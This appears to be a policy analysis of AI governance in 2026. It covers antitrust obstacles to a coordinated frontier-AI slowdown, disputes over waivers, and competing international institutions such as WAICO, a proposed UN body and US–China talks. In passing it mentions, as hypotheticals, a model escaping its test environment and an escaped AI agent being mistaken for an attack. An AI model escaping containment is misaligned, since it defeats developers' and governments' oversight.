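American antitrust law may forbid the second step of Amodei's plan. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit production, without hearing the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, fears that a court could treat a joint pause the same way.

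He applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once the model meets set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
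- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still limits another's products.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court could condemn it automatically.

The features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments and penalties for breaking them, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competition on price would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation before finding out.

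On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as an acceptance. They present Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent.

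The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their weakest point is probably the alleged agreement, since Altman and Elon Musk endorsed pacing only in general terms, and the promise Altman matched was about evaluators rather than speed. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a judge refused SpaceXAI's request in November to separate itself from the case. The ruling did not settle whether the companies broke the law.

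### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wants the US government to issue a narrow waiver for safety talks between competitors. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

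Other officials think existing law already leaves enough room for developers to cooperate. Justice Department antitrust chief Stanley Woodward offered to meet any developer with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that assured companies they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for agreements on the pace of development or release dates. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would likewise protect only the sharing of information about certain dangers.

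Much of the disagreement over antitrust waivers disappears when different kinds of cooperation between companies are considered separately. Companies probably don't need a waiver to warn one another about a model that escapes its test environment, but they may need one to agree on a limit to the pace of AI development. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance would not fully protect the companies, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

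An American waiver would not apply in Europe either. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

There is a precedent for an antitrust waiver. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to protect competing medical suppliers from antitrust claims so they could plan together during the pandemic. But those companies were trying to supply more, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to supply less.

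Felstead prefers a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Government supervision might also protect a slowdown run by Hassabis's body. In 1975, for example, the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given a federal agency power over those rates. Both routes require Congress to act, which would bring the delay that voluntary coordination was meant to avoid.

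### Are early rules and delays worth the cost?

Opponents of early regulation argue that it will lock in lawmakers' mistakes. Lawfare observes that many bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology, although Amodei describes it as complex, changing and impossible to understand fully. An outdated threshold could burden harmless models for years while missing dangerous ones.

Delay also has a downside. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. By his own view, people could die because a slowdown postponed those cures. He accepts this because he expects the extra time to prevent something worse, but someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely would reasonably disagree.

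Rivals might gain from a slowdown too. President Trump rejected the idea because he did not want to give up the American lead over China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. The investor Michael Burry suspects that leading companies want to hold back their domestic competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that METR receives some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. This connection is a fair reason to want several evaluators. Still, METR takes no payment from AI companies, and its finding that Anthropic was speeding up was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

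Defenders of adaptive rules reply that a law does not have to settle every technical question. Legislators can require testing and incident reports now and let an agency change the thresholds later. Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so a state could fill a gap without waiting for Congress. This flexibility is a good answer to the concern that thresholds will become outdated, but a weaker one if legislators have misunderstood the danger itself, because an agency can only adjust the rules it has.

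Amodei replies that the United States can use chip controls to protect its lead over China while it slows down. The New Indian Express tests this against a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind races to catch up. That outcome ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, giving China evidence about accidents could do more to support a slowdown than further export controls.

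Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei's plan is too timid. He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

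In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommend that governments prepare for a slowdown without deciding yet whether to have one. They favor steps that would do little harm if fears about self-improvement turned out to be exaggerated, but would make a slowdown possible if they did not. Training evaluators and building ways to verify an agreement would fit that description. Both take time, and a government that began only after a dangerous model appeared would have no quick way to check who had stopped development.

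## Should there be one central institution or several overlapping ones?

Governments that want to check or slow AI development also have to decide where to negotiate. Some writers want a single organisation with broad authority. In 2026, the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog published a proposal for a treaty body that would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the technology. Others expect a regime complex, in which several institutions overlap and none is in charge.

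### What other regimes suggest

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) addresses this question using the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade governance is highly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

A central body has more political weight. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules, which shows the WTO's influence. But this example also counts against centralisation, because the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, agreed before the WTO existed, were among its most useful features. Another argument for centralisation is that separate agreements can work against each other, as when the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs despite their effect on the climate.

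Centralisation also saves money. Every environmental agreement has its own meetings and reports, and poor countries and charities struggle to keep up with them all. Several AI bodies would also have to compete for the same few technical experts.

The main drawback of a central institution is slowness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months of trade talks to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially slow because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more about AI than governments do.

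A central institution can also fail to adapt when the problem changes. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. A single body gives lobbyists one place to concentrate their efforts, although rich companies and countries can also afford to send people to every meeting of a fragmented system. Governments might lose interest in better proposals if a flagship AI organisation failed publicly, and one that survived but achieved nothing could hinder them.

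Institutions face a trade-off between broad membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement to include the United States, but it later withdrew. Smaller, separate agreements sometimes attract a country that would refuse a complete package.

### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever institution seems likely to give the best result, or creating a new one. Rich countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted attempts to handle it in the UN's trade and development body, pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then moved it to the WTO, over developing countries' protests.

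Weaker parties can also move negotiations to another forum. When arms talks stalled in the 1990s, campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside them. Most countries have joined the resulting Ottawa Treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Activists have threatened to bypass the slow UN talks on autonomous weapons in the same way.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that forum shopping can help or hurt, and that success usually depends on power. They don't choose between one institution and many, arguing that a flexible, powerful body with a manageable set of issues would be an improvement, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate and fill gaps. They also warn that the real obstacle may be rivalry between countries,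 which a new organisation would not remove.

### The case for a regime complex

Klein and Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues that several institutions will emerge whether or not anyone plans it, because AI raises too many different problems, involves too many kinds of actors and divides the major powers too deeply for one body to handle.

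They also see advantages in having several institutions. Governments could work on science, access and military uses at the same time in separate institutions. Each institution could have the members it needs, so the UN could include every country while a small group moved faster. Countries could also begin with non-binding principles, since treaties on many AI issues will be impossible for some time.

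Klein and Patrick take climate policy as their model, which combines treaties, the IPCC, several funds, development banks and networks of cities. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented. A regime complex, or set of overlapping institutions, can contain gaps and duplicated work, and a country that dislikes one institution can set up another to compete with it. Klein and Patrick suggest agreeing on shared principles early and including rival countries where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to the Bletchley summit.

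Government testing bodies are a small example of the looser approach. Lawfare estimates that political coordination in a central AI organisation would cost roughly $50 million to $500 million, and argues that this difficulty helps explain why some countries chose a network of national institutes, which can share information without everyone's consent.

### The plans now competing

| Plan | Members or supporters | Intended powers | Main absentees | Progress by early December 2026 |
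|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Training, joint projects and common standards for civilian AI | United States and all EU countries | Agreement signed; China has ratified it |
| UN institution | 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and the European Commission | Set standards, help verify them and call countries together when a model crosses a threshold | United States, China, Britain and France | A joint statement |
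| OpenAI's US-led forum | None yet | Set standards and give access to AI | China's place is unclear | A company proposal |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Talks and contact about incidents | Every other country | Announced in September; leaders discussed AI in November |
| Manchester Compact | Britain, which will seek support in the G20 | Principles on human control, disclosure and independent checks | Most countries outside the G20 | Planned for 2027 |

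### WAICO

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as many African and Asian countries (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight others that signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania.

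The WAICO agreement creates a secretariat and a council of all members. According to Magliveras (2026), the council should decide by consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of members must be present for a quorum, so if WAICO had 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision. The fallback vote should protect WAICO from the deadlock that consensus has caused in the climate talks.

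But few of the decisions WAICO can make would restrain anyone. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training officials, aligning national rules and supporting open-source development, but not inspecting data centres or blocking models. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could one day produce binding rules, and that the UN might then find them hard to ignore.

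Companies and individuals can help fund the organisation if the council approves and the money does not distort its aims. The second condition could be hard to apply to a large donation from an AI developer.

The agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) needs three ratifications to enter into force. China ratified it first (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Russia's government accepted it in November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, but it is unclear whether a third country has completed the process. Members have already met in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for fair and affordable access to models and computing power (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

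### What China and developing countries want

Chinese officials describe WAICO as a "useful supplement" to the UN, which they want to remain the main channel for AI governance, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. At the launch, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars. He also called for AI to stay under human control and objected to governments defining national security too broadly, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. The United States justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, so his objection serves China's interests as well as those of poorer countries.

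Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report led jointly from Beijing and Cambridge, similarly argue for a system centred on the UN and argue that export controls leave less room for countries to cooperate on safety.

Access to technology attracts many members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Ethiopia's technology ministry presented membership as part of its commitment to AI and to stronger digital partnerships, according to *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026). Görgen, who advises Brazil's industry ministry, fears that institutions created only in Washington and allied forums would manage the economic transition for their members and leave everyone else with the costs (*The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, 2026).

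European experts are divided on how much WAICO matters. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 warns that it could make state control of information more acceptable, even if it never replaces existing bodies. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank, sees it mostly as a new way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. Her reading fits WAICO's known activities better so far. She adds that WAICO could improve safety if it led to stricter testing of Chinese models, which many developing countries use because they are cheap.

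### The leaders' call and the Manchester Compact

The September call by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister goes further than WAICO, proposing mandatory testing and an institution under the UN that could help verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement is not binding and does not specify which capability thresholds would trigger a meeting. Countries would have to negotiate these terms.

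The call's weakness is that its 22 endorsers govern few of the companies that would be tested. They could still set conditions for selling models in their own markets, as the EU does, but they could not send evaluators into an American or Chinese laboratory without permission.

Britain did not sign the call and has its own plan. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the Manchester Compact, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants agreement on these principles before a dedicated British AI law.

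The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes the United States, China, India and the EU, but it decides by consensus and cannot enforce what it agrees. If Britain waits for the compact before legislating, one reluctant government could delay British law as well.

### The American and European positions

The Trump administration opposes a central institution. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. Part of the reason, according to Chatham House, is that the United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little by letting others do so.

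The administration does cooperate with chosen partners through its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. The initiative is closer to an alliance for building AI than a body for controlling it. OpenAI's proposed forum would add standards that the administration has not asked its partners to accept. In November, China's ambassador invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

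The EU is keeping several options open. It has joined Pax Silica, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen endorsed the call for a UN institution. Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* reports that China has also invited the Commission into WAICO and that the Commission has told national experts about the offer. Europe's own attempt at a wider treaty is moving slowly. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but Magliveras found that no country had ratified it almost two years later.

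### How the predictions have held up

Klein and Patrick were right that several institutions would emerge. WAICO took only a year from proposal to signature, but this is weak evidence that large organisations can move quickly, because WAICO mainly offers countries help, while Kyoto required them to cut emissions. The trade-off between attracting members and imposing strict rules explains the difference in speed better than the number of institutions does.

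The new bodies do not contradict one another much yet, because few of them have rules. Their memberships also overlap enough that the world has not split neatly into a Chinese and a Western camp. South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan, for example, belong to WAICO and endorsed the September call. These countries could carry proposals between the groups. But they also have to pay for more meetings, and a government that dislikes a strict proposal in one forum can say it prefers another.

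The important gaps remain. None of the five plans has produced a duty to test a model, and the only new arrangement for incidents connects just two countries.

### Could the United States and China do most of it?

By the estimates above, the United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI cluster performance, so an agreement between them could cover most frontier training without waiting for nearly 200 governments. Nuclear arms control worked similarly. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, almost entirely because Washington and Moscow reduced theirs, partly under bilateral treaties.

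The United States and China have begun talks on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

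None of this limits what either country can build, but a channel would still be valuable if it stopped one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. A limit on training would need verification, and Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to its model weights. The inspection methods described earlier are designed to avoid such access, but they are not ready.

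An agreement between the United States and China would also cover less of the field as training became cheaper, and the two countries would need help from the Netherlands and South Korea to keep control of chips.

Other countries would get some protection without limiting their own developers, but would lose their say over how much risk is acceptable. Europe was in this position under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which removed American and Soviet missiles that threatened European cities. European governments had no vote when the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. The two AI powers might also agree to keep the best models for themselves. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental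 AI cooperation organization* (2026).

An agreement that starts with two countries can expand to include others. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 and then negotiated with countries that had no nuclear weapons. Those countries obtained stronger language on peaceful nuclear technology and a promise to pursue disarmament. They had bargaining power because the treaty needed their signatures. In a US–China agreement on AI, suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines would have similar power, but most of WAICO's members would not.
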